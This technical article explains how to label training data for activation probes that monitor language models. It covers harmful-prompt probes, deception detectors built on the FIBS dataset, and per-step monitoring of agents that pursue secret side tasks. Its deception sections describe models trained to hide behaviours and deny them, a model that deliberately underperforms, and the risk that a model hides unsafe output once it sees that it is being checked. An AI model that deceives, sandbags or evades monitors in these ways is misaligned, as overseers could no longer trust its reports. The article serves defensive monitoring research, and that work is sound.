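# Choosing labels for activation probes: whole prompts, whole responses or single tokens

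## What a probe reads and what its labels describe

An activation probe is a small classifier. It takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, and estimates whether the text has some property, such as containing a harmful request, a lie or a made-up date. It learns from labelled examples, and one label can describe a whole prompt, a whole response or a single token. Monitors use probes because they need little extra compute. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so only running the probe adds compute, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) specifies that this saving applies only to text the monitored model has already processed. Other text requires one extra pass through the model.

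### From text to a probability

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change to each vector and adds it to that vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, so a 300-token answer has 300 activations at each layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

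Most simple probes use a single layer, and the best layer varies with the task. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared candidate layers in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and chose layer 31. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) placed their probe for the same model at layer 76, 95% of the way through the model.

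A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (1.0, 0.5), and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 1, and p is about 0.73.

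Training adjusts w and b while the language model stays fixed. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the label y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0. Each training step moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, which is 0.27h if the label is 1 and −0.73h if it is 0. So if an annotator writes 0 when the right label is 1, this example moves the weights in the opposite direction, and nearly three times as far as the correct label would.

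Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without altering the model. They also noted that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In practice, the activations, the labels and any penalty on large weights therefore determine what the probe learns.

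A probe can pick up information that never reaches the model's output. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 yes-or-no questions in which the stated evidence contradicted common sense. A linear probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. But a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not the activations hold any signal, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out. That study therefore tests its probe on held-out examples and repeats the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to see how well a probe scores when the labels are meaningless.

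### Label unit, read position and decision unit

Anyone who builds a monitor has to make three choices that are easy to confuse. The label unit is the piece of text that one label describes. The read position is the token or tokens whose activations the probe uses. The decision unit is the piece of text the monitor acts on, such as a response it blocks or a name it underlines.

The text a monitor learns from, the text it scores and the text it acts on can all differ. For example, a monitor can learn from labels on whole responses, score every token, and block the whole response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this at Anthropic. Each training example is an exchange, meaning a prompt together with its response, and has one label for whether it contains harmful content. The probe scores every token because users see the response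 while the model is still writing it. A high score sends the exchange to a further check, which uses more compute and can end in a refusal.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label whole responses, and count a response as positive if it contains even one statement that the model believes to be false. Their linear probes, however, read only the last token before the end of the turn. To monitor a software agent, they add a follow-up question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compare the probe's scores on the two. This comparison is used to classify the agent's step, even though the probe reads a token from a reply that the agent did not write.

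Such mismatches are acceptable, but they limit what a score means. Suppose a probe trained on exchange labels gives token 57 a score of 0.9. This suggests that exchanges with activations like this one tended to be harmful, but it doesn't establish that the harm is at token 57.

### A biography under three kinds of label

In an invented example, a user asks for a short biography of a nineteenth-century botanist, and the model writes 300 tokens containing twelve checkable details (dates, places, posts and book titles). Ten are correct, but the year of birth is wrong and the botanist never won the medal that the answer mentions. The twelve details take up 36 tokens, including two for the wrong year and four for the medal.

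The prompt label is 0, for harmless. That is enough for a monitor for dangerous requests, but it is useless for checking facts because the label would be the same however many of the twelve details were right.

The response's label depends on what the annotator has to judge. It is 0 for harmful content and 1 for containing a false detail. The annotator cannot label it for deception from the text alone, because the definition that Hollinsworth and colleagues use requires the model to believe that what it states is false, and this model may simply have got the year wrong. A label of 1 for false details does not show how many there are or where they are, and it also covers the ten correct details. Obeso and colleagues make this case against labelling long answers as a whole, because such answers mix true and false claims.

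Token labels for false details consist of six 1s and 294 0s. They show where the errors are, but the 0s don't all mean the same thing. Thirty are on details that someone checked and found correct, and the other 264 are on the text in between, which gets a 0 by default. The 1s can also cover too much. Obeso and colleagues note that in a phrase like "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Token labels don't determine whether two errors are enough to withhold the answer. They also can't mark omissions, so a biography that leaves out its subject's conviction for fraud could mislead readers and still have 300 correct 0s.

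### What an activation can reflect

In each layer, a step called attention lets the vector at one position take in a weighted mix of information from other positions. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please", the weights at the last position are about 31%, 44% and 25%, so the vector for "please" draws mostly on the two words before it.

Models that write text one token at a time use causal attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose the wrong year in the biography occupies tokens 41 and 42. The activation at token 20 would be the same if the model had later written the right year. The activation at token 42 is the first that can reflect the complete error, and only the activation at token 300, the last token, can reflect the whole answer.

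An early activation may still help to predict what comes later, because the model generates the rest from that state. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict how the model will respond. But one prompt can lead to different answers, even without deliberate randomness. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) always had the model pick its most likely next token and changed only how many texts the hardware processed together. In a common low-precision number format, rounding differences alone led two runs to produce different tokens by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all the configurations in the study, 0.076% of probe verdicts at the prompt changed between runs, compared with 12.9% where the generated text had diverged. Labeling a prompt activation by the response therefore attributes to the prompt some things that were decided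 only in the later text.

A last-token reading avoids that problem, and it can summarise a text. Whether it does so well is an empirical matter:

- The exact token matters. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the last token was at first a line break that the chat format adds to every prompt. Moving the probe to the last token of the actual text raised its accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%.
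- Models differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that last-token probes worked in five models but were near chance in most layers of a sixth.
- So do tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly at recognising high-stakes conversations, and that probes which draw on all the tokens did best. They suggest that the evidence in such conversations is often spread across the whole text.

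The number of labels also matters. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared the last token with a learned weighting of the last 64 positions on a task about truth. With 100 labels, the last token gave the lower error in all three model sizes. With 10,000 labels, the learned weighting had the lower error, by 0.025 to 0.046. Presumably a probe needs a fair number of examples to learn how to weight the positions.

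### AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

A probe that gave every token of the biography a 0 would be right 98% of the time but find none of the positive tokens, so researchers seldom rely on plain accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that score above a threshold, which the evaluator sets so that a stated share of negatives also score above it.

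Suppose two probes each score fourteen responses, four with a false detail (P) and ten without (N).

| Probe | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Recall with no false alarms | Recall at a 20% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P N P P N P N N N N N N N N | 0.90 | 25% | 100% |
| B | P P P N N N N P N N N N N N | 0.90 | 75% | 75% |

Four positives and ten negatives form 40 positive-negative pairs. Probe A ranks the four positives above 10, 9, 9 and 8 negatives, so it orders 36 of the 40 pairs correctly, which gives a score of 0.90. Probe B ranks them above 10, 10, 10 and 6 negatives, which gives the same score. But someone who wants to block responses automatically should prefer B, while someone who passes alarms on to a second check may well prefer A.

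Published results also show that a probe with a high AUROC can miss many positives at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, although the AUROC of their chosen design averaged above 0.95 on the development data. In Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. AUROC and recall can also move in opposite directions. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on at most ten positives and added many negatives. On a different kind of message from the training data, AUROC rose by 0.012 while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.031.

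An evaluator also needs many negatives to establish that a threshold has a low false positive rate. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent negatives to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The same formula gives 299 negatives for a rate of 1%.

A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per response or per task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on one task, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. For a 300-token answer with a 1% false positive rate per token and an alarm whenever any token crosses the threshold, the same calculation gives 95%. Scores on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure could be far lower, and measuring it requires counting false alarms on whole responses.

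## Labelling whole prompts as harmful or harmless

A prompt label is a single judgement about everything the user sent. The monitor usually acts on the whole prompt too, by blocking it or passing it to a further check, so a harmless prompt can cause at most one false alarm.

### From a written policy to a threshold

Annotators need a written policy because people draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, counts a request as harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm, and specifies that dangerous vocabulary alone is not enough. Under this rule, asking for help spreading malware is harmful, but asking for help analysing it during an authorised investigation is not.

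The developer then takes four steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts, and give each one a label under the policy.
2. Run each prompt through the model once and store the activation of its last token, or a vector that pools several tokens.
3. Train the probe on these activations and labels.
4. Score a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts and choose a threshold that only an acceptable share of them exceeds. With 10,000 such prompts and an allowance of 1%, the threshold lies between the 100th and 101st highest scores.

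The threshold needs to be chosen again when the traffic changes. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless prompts in their validation data. On harmless text prompts from other sources, the same thresholds flagged between 0.2% and 6%, depending on the model.

Prompt labels take the least work to produce. An annotator makes one decision per prompt, without checking facts or marking words. Nobody has to generate or read answers, and the same labelled prompts can be used for any number of models. Sometimes the probe can be reused too. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. Across two test collections, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

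The monitor can also act before the model starts its answer, because the model has computed the activations for the whole prompt by then. If the probe flags the prompt, the system can refuse without generating an answer. In Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), *Safety Beyond the Interface*, the probe ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. A separate guard model that screens prompts adds processing time, and often a network delay, to every request.

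### The high-stakes interactions study

McKenzie and colleagues labelled whole inputs by stakes instead of harmfulness. They define an input as high-stakes if it indicates that the model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Many harmless requests meet this definition, such as those for medical or investment advice.

Their training data is synthetic. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on telltale words, so they had it write pairs of high- and low-stakes situations first. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. The messages vary in tone, length and style, and they are in English, French,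 German or Hindi.

GPT-4o also scored every message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, and kept about 8,000. A classifier that only counts words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, and the researchers removed messages containing the words that contributed most to its errors.

For testing, the researchers used six existing collections, including chat conversations, medical reports, social media posts about mental health and prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour. GPT-4o also labelled these, and the researchers again left out the ambiguous cases. To check the labels, they annotated 20 items from each collection themselves, with two people per item. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o in 86.7% of cases and with each other in 77.6%. Agreement was lowest on the Aya Redteaming collection,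 at 75.0% with GPT-4o and 58.3% between annotators. Many items in that collection require cultural background knowledge.

Based on these figures, GPT-4o seems to be a reasonable substitute for a human annotator on this question. But the check covers only 120 items, from collections without the ambiguous cases, and agreement is probably lower on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may just have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

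On the six test collections, the attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916. That is a good result for a probe trained only on synthetic messages, and it is comparable to the results of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, which need about a million times as much compute. Three designs did best, and the differences between them were small:

- The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It did best on the development data.
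- The softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. It came out slightly ahead on the test data.
- The mean probe weights all tokens equally. It did best when there were few training examples.

A probe that takes the highest token score did relatively well on doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because a few specific words are enough to identify high stakes there.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases, 12 percentage points more than the best probe. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable because flagged cases only get a closer look. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it.

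The probe made some odd errors on hand-written test prompts. It classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" changed the classification. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes prompt, and so did ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

### Harmfulness or surface patterns

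Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that prompt probes mostly recognise wording rather than harmfulness. They trained each probe on the last token's activation at the final layer, using up to 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one harmful and one harmless. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same datasets, but on HarmBench and AdvBench, two unfamiliar datasets containing only harmful prompts, they flagged between 0% and 43% as harmful.

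Three further tests looked for the cause:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on prompts from the training datasets, and mostly above 95%. High accuracy on such data therefore doesn't require any grasp of harmfulness.
- **Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts and kept their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The right verdict was now "harmless", but the probes gave it in only 8% to 37% of cases. After GPT-4o had also changed the instruction wording, they were right in 83% to 100% of cases.
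- **Trigger words.** XSTest is a collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these.

This is strong evidence that these probes relied on surface patterns, but weaker evidence against prompt probes in general. When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the relevant information was available to them. But a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can separate the two by wording alone, so training does little to make it use that information. Using other layers or more complex classifiers made little difference, which also suggests that the training data was the problem. The study reports accuracy at a fixed decision boundary, so it doesn't establish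 how badly the probes ranked the unfamiliar prompts.

More recent results on unfamiliar data are better, but they don't remove the concern. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 benchmarks and tested probes on attack datasets left out of training. On two of the harder datasets, one of them HarmBench, the AUROC for a Llama model was about 0.80. They then appended a short instruction to classify the prompt, applied the probe to the instruction's last token, and removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised the AUROC on those two datasets to about 0.90, and the average gain was up to 0.04. Asking for the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

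Tsatsos compared probes with classifiers that use only the text. XSTest suits this comparison because it pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On a second collection, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

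Probes tend to score highest on the easiest tests. Khatri and colleagues report 98.5% recall and 99.7% precision on WildJailbreak, so nearly all the prompts their probe flagged were harmful. But they trained and tested on the same dataset and excluded its disguised attacks, so the objection by Wang and colleagues fully applies. On AEGIS 2.0, another dataset with prompt labels, recall was 81% and precision was 86%.

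Schwarz's study shows most clearly what better data can achieve. It pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and in a similar form. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless datasets. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on a broad test and between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. With thresholds from the original data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other types of classifier trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

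When Schwarz trained probes for three of the models on matched pairs, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs and was at least 0.930 on two other collections of pairs. So a developer can largely correct this error by labelling more prompts of the right kind, especially harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. But a classifier that counts words reached 0.955 after the same kind of training, so the improvement doesn't prove that the probes had learned what harm is. Labelling more prompts also can't reveal facts that are missing from the text. If a security consultant and a burglar send the same request, a probe can't tell them apart because the activations are the same.

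### Last token or average

Azov and colleagues compared two ways of reading a prompt. Their detector, SALLIE, looks for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (text meant to override the instructions the model is supposed to follow). At each of several layers, it finds the stored training activations most similar to the new prompt's and calculates the share that came from attacks. It then averages these shares across the layers. The table gives the results for text prompts, with thresholds chosen on validation data.

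| Model | Reading | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Last token | 77% | 6% |
| Gemma-3 | Mean of all tokens | 88% | 86% |
| Phi-3.5 | Last token | 66% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Mean of all tokens | 86% | 83% |

A detector that flags more than four in five harmless prompts is useless, so the last token is clearly the better choice here. In the high-stakes study, however, the mean did better than the last token. The results may differ because an attack may consist of a few words, which averaging dilutes, whereas evidence of high stakes is often more spread out. Alternatively, the mean readings in SALLIE may have ranked the prompts reasonably well but needed a different threshold on the test data. The SALLIE comparison reports error rates at one threshold per setting and no AUROC, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. For prompts with images,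 the mean did slightly better than the last token on Gemma-3 and worse on Phi-3.5. Anyone who builds a prompt monitor should probably try both readings on their own traffic.

### Refusals, harmful answers and long documents

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the model declines. The prompt is labelled harmful, although the exchange contains no harmful help. An alarm is correct if the aim is to find users who seek such help, but false if the aim is to keep harmful text from reaching users. A false alarm may also deprive the user of a safe alternative the model would have offered.

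In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompt labels differ from response labels. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Across 41,944 prompt-response pairs, the two labels agreed only 50.46% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 509 prompts got a harmful response from any model. Of those, 159 got harmful responses from exactly one model and 18 from all seven.

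The gap may be different for plainly harmful requests, because only 520 of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious come from a dataset of such requests. The rest are labelled as prompt injections, which need not ask for anything dangerous. The models are also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters. But whatever the size of the gap, a prompt's label is the same whichever model answers, so collecting more of these labels can't help a probe predict which requests a given model will refuse.

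Labels based on the model's actual responses could teach it that, but they require generating and judging an answer for every prompt. The prompt alone would still leave some uncertainty about whether the response will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues trained text classifiers on prompts with their responses, then withheld the responses at test time. Four of the five classifiers flagged more safe exchanges than harmful ones. With the responses included, 58% to 64% of the flagged exchanges were harmful. A probe might do better from the prompt alone, since it reads the activations of the model that is about to answer, but the study didn't test probes.

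The opposite case is a harmless prompt with a harmful answer. If someone asks how to get a bathroom really clean and the model recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases toxic gas, the correct prompt label is 0, so a probe that classifies the prompt correctly will miss the harm. This looks rare in the data from Mishra and colleagues, whose totals imply that only about 2% to 4% of the 1,535 harmful responses followed prompts labelled benign. However, they count a response as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent, so dangerous advice to a well-meaning user would mostly not count. Labelling prompts as high-stakes instead can help a little, because a monitor could send questions about medicines or chemicals for closer inspection, but a person or another system would still have to read the answer.

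A probe can also miss a short harmful passage in a long document. McKenzie and colleagues found that a high-stakes request could get a lower score when it was part of a low-stakes one, as in a prompt that asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The correct label for the whole prompt is still 1, but a harmful line that takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token document contributes only 1% of a mean reading. A last-token reading works only if the model has carried the relevant information to that token. Adding long prompts with a single harmful line to the training data can fix some of this. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones.

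Whether a line is harmful also depends on its context. A moderator may paste in a threatening message and ask whether it breaks a website's rules, while another user may paste in the same message and ask for a more frightening version. If the message comes first in both prompts, only the tokens after it can distinguish the two requests. A probe can learn this distinction from prompt labels, because the first prompt is labelled 0 (harmless) and the second 1 (harmful).

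Labels on whole prompts don't show where a harmful line is, no matter how many labelled documents are added. To delete an injected instruction from a web page and let the model read the rest, a developer needs a method that finds the instruction, and labels on smaller pieces of text to check that method against.

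## Labelling whole responses as deceptive or honest

An annotator can label a response for harmful content just by reading it. To label it as deceptive, the annotator also needs to know what the model believes, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same. For example, a response that gives the wrong year of birth for a botanist could be either.

Researchers usually label deception per response, mainly because their evidence about what the model believes, such as an instruction to lie in the prompt, normally concerns the whole response. They could instead label the tokens of each false statement, but then they would have to establish what the model believes about every statement separately.

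### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Let r be the model's last response and C everything that comes before it, including any reasoning the model wrote first. The transcript is positive if r asserts at least one statement s for which

Bel(not s | C)

holds, meaning that the model, given C, believes s to be false.

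A response with eleven honest statements and one lie therefore gets the same label as a response with twelve lies. Multiple-instance learning, which uses labels on groups to learn to score single items, starts from the same rule. Misleading answers that contain no falsehood are labelled negative (0). For example, a model that recommends an investment fund without mentioning its high fees gets a 0 as long as it believes everything it states.

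Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The transcript contains clear evidence for it. For example, a database reports that a customer's account is on hold, and the model tells the customer that the account is in good standing.
- The model gives this answer when nothing pushes it towards another. The researchers asked models multiple-choice exam questions ten times each and kept the questions on which all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pointed to a different option, and counted the response as deceptive if the model switched.
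- The model's training must have instilled the belief. This covers well-known facts, as well as hidden goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

Evidence in the transcript is the most convenient kind, because the label holds for any competent model and researchers can reuse the transcript. Neutral questioning has to be repeated for every model, and it can mislead, since a model that takes the hint for reliable information may have changed its mind instead of lying. In that experiment, however, the probes read the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. A "yes" is false whether or not the model changed its mind.

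### When the model may not hold the assumed belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of published models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most families found little evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said. A probe that doesn't flag these models' supposed lies may therefore be working correctly.

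Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, which reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it in their answers. Some, for instance, treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The team discarded responses when the reasoning contained no clear sign of the belief. They also tested the gender models on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other.

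Two probes that had done well on lies that a prompt asked for did worse on these models. One averages its scores over the tokens of the response, and its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The other is applied to the reply to a follow-up question about lying, and its median AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these hidden behaviours and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English. Asking each model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

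The researchers suspect that the maths model doesn't always believe it underperforms, in which case some of its denials are not lies. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but a low AUROC alone could be due to either a bad probe or bad labels.

Their own model shows most clearly that the same text can need different labels. Its instructions identify the user as either an enterprise customer or a free-account user. With enterprise customers, the model steers questions about graphics chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so when asked. With free users it has no such goal, so the same denial is true, and an annotator who saw only the denials could not tell which were false. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2%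 of the free-account ones.

### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues released the FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset in October 2026. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each built from a different source or type of situation. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. Most are chats, but others are games of social deception, reports on the results of software tools, and documents of up to 190,000 tokens.

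Nineteen families start from an existing conversation, honest or deceptive, and add a follow-up question with a reply. In the simplest case, this gives four combinations:

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | 0 |
| Honest | "No" | 1 |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | 1 |
| Deceptive | "No" | 0 |

The label describes only the last reply, so admitting an earlier lie is labelled honest and retracting a true answer is labelled deceptive. The same words therefore appear under both labels. A third of the follow-up replies are stock phrases, which a probe can't classify by their wording alone. It has to use information about the earlier answer. Reliance on wording was the main weakness of the prompt probes that Wang and colleagues tested.

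To reduce labelling errors, the researchers generated 455,899 candidate transcripts and kept each one only if four inexpensive language models all agreed with its label. They then removed some transcripts so that reply length and the number of messages would not indicate the label. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, judged random samples from every family and disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of labels (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%).

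That rate is low, but it measures agreement with another model that applies the same written rules. Requiring four judges to agree also removes many borderline cases, so labels on ordinary traffic would probably contain more errors. The false replies may also differ from ordinary lies because a model usually wrote them under an instruction to deceive, which the researchers then deleted from the transcript. That model was rarely the one they later probed.

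The researchers trained four kinds of probe on these labels. Each probe uses activations from six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, and produces one score per transcript. The AUROC figures are for probes on Qwen3.5-397B, tested on held-out FIBS transcripts.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it computes a score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Last token of the reply | Averages linear probes, one per layer | 0.925 |
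| MLPEnsemble | Last token of the reply | Averages small neural networks, one per layer | 0.956 |
| EFC | Last question and reply | Applies a linear classifier to the average activation and to measures of how activations vary together across tokens | 0.997 |
| Axial | Last question and reply | Uses a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers | 0.998 |

The figure for the two single-token designs is the mean across individual layers, so a score averaged over layers may do somewhat better. Even so, reading more tokens seems to help a lot on this kind of data.

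More training data also helped. The researchers varied the number of transcripts from 3,000 to 152,980 and tested the probes on software agents, a setting unlike most of the training data. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC for all four probes on all three models. Most gains were small, between 0.0005 and 0.026, but one neural-network probe gained 0.175. With 15,000 or more transcripts, drawing the same number from more families made little difference. The first few tens of thousands of labels therefore matter most for someone with a limited budget.

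### Asking the model after it has answered

In a 300-token response, the lie may be at the start, at the end or in several places, so last-token and average readings have the same weaknesses as with long prompts. The developer can avoid choosing between them by appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a one-word reply, then running the probe on the reply's activations. To process the question, the model has to draw on its earlier response through attention, so evidence from anywhere in the response can reach the reply. The reply also has the same form however long the response is.

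As in the agent monitor described earlier, the developer fills in the reply once as "Yes" and once as "No". The contrast score is the difference between the probe's two scores. If the probe gives 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", the contrast score is 0.5, which suggests that "Yes" is the false reply and therefore that the response was untruthful. If the topic of the conversation, such as fraud, raises both scores by 0.1, the contrast score stays the same.

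Cooney and colleagues use a similar question but a different label. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie, and asked which country a famous city is in. They then asked whether the model had lied, and trained a probe on the activation at its yes-or-no reply. The probe is meant to detect a lie in the earlier message, whether or not the model confesses. In FIBS, by contrast, a truthful confession is a negative example, so anyone combining such datasets has to relabel one of them.

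The wording of the question matters most for small models. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions for monitoring agents, ranging from a general one about the user's intent to a specific one about a hidden side task. On one benchmark, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 for models in the same family with at least 9 billion.

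The method also works for properties other than honesty. Tillman and Mossing call it prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They placed a passage in a message to a version of GPT-4o, added a question about it, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token before the model's answer. They tested the method on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

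Prompted probes did better than probes that read the last token without a question, especially when there were few labelled examples. They also generalised as well or better to new kinds of text, such as other languages after training on English. Asking the model directly also worked well and needs no labels, but probes with enough training data could beat it, and did so by a wide margin on the factual questions. Adding the model's answer as an input to the probe brought no substantial improvement, so the two methods seem to use much the same information.

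The main disadvantage is the extra computation. Tillman and Mossing convert the conversation to plain text inside a new message, so the model has to process all of it again. If the question comes after the passage, the model can do this once and reuse the result for many questions, each of which adds only a few tokens. Putting a question before the passage as well gave slightly better results but prevented this reuse. A follow-up in the original conversation can take even less computation if the system has kept the earlier computations and doesn't change the earlier text.

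Asking the question also reveals that someone is checking, and Tillman and Mossing warn that this could prompt a model to hide its unsafe output. This risk doesn't arise when a probe only reads activations the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing take their good results on wrong answers as a sign that such hiding is not yet a problem, but that is weak evidence because GPT-4o had no particular reason to conceal those mistakes.

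### Step labels for agents

An agent that edits files or sends messages may work for an hour before it does anything wrong, so one label for the whole run is of little use to a monitor that has to intervene. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead label each step, meaning the model's reasoning, one tool call and its result. Their tests use the SHADE-Arena and BashArena benchmarks. In some runs the agent has only an ordinary task, and in others it also has a secret side task that the user did not ask for.

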